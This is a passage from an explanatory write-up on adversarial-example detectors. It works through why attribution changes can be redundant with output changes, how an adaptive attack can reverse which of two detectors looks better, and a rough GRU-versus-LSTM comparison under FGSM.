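The first factor is the change in the output, which PASA already measures. The second depends only on the noise and the weights. If the products Δᵢwᵢ are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the second factor is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for every input. With that noise, the attributions change three times as much as the output for both ordinary and adversarial images, so measuring them adds no information beyond the change in the output.

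Bhusal and colleagues use this link to argue that attributions should change under attack because the output changes. But in this simple case, the same link makes the attributions redundant. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel varies from input to input, so the attributions could contain information that the class scores don't.

### How an adaptive attack can reverse a ranking

Suppose two detectors protect the same classifier, and each wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. An oblivious attack fools the classifier on 800 of 1,000 attempts. Detector A catches 95% of those 800, so 40 of the 1,000 attempts (4%) succeed. Detector B catches 75%, so 200 (20%) succeed.

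The attacker then designs a separate attack for each detector. Both attacks still fool the classifier 80% of the time, but detector A now catches only 20% of those inputs and detector B catches 60%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end success, oblivious attack | 80% × 5% = 4% | 80% × 25% = 20% |
| End-to-end success, adaptive attack | 80% × 80% = 64% | 80% × 40% = 32% |

Detector A lets through a fifth as many oblivious attacks as detector B, but twice as many adaptive ones. If a paper reported only the oblivious attack, readers who expect adaptive attacks would choose the wrong detector.

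The better choice depends on the share p of attacks that are adaptive. The overall attack success rate is 4% + 60%·p against detector A and 20% + 12%·p against detector B. These rates are equal when p is one third, so detector A is better below that share and detector B is better above it. An operator can't assume the share will stay low, because attackers have more reason to design an adaptive attack once they learn how well it works.

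A ranking can also reverse without an adaptive attack if the detectors protect different classifiers. In Maseno and colleagues' larger test, the GRU's detector had a higher AUC than the LSTM's, 0.732 to 0.705. But FGSM changed 47.0% of the GRU's predictions and only 37.4% of the LSTM's, and each detector missed a little over a quarter of the changes. About 13% of attempts therefore changed the GRU's prediction without being detected, compared with about 10% for the LSTM. If each undetected change counts as a success for the attacker, the GRU was easier to attack despite its better detector. The comparison is rough because the two detectors had slightly different false positive rates, and both needed the original window, which an operator wouldn't have.
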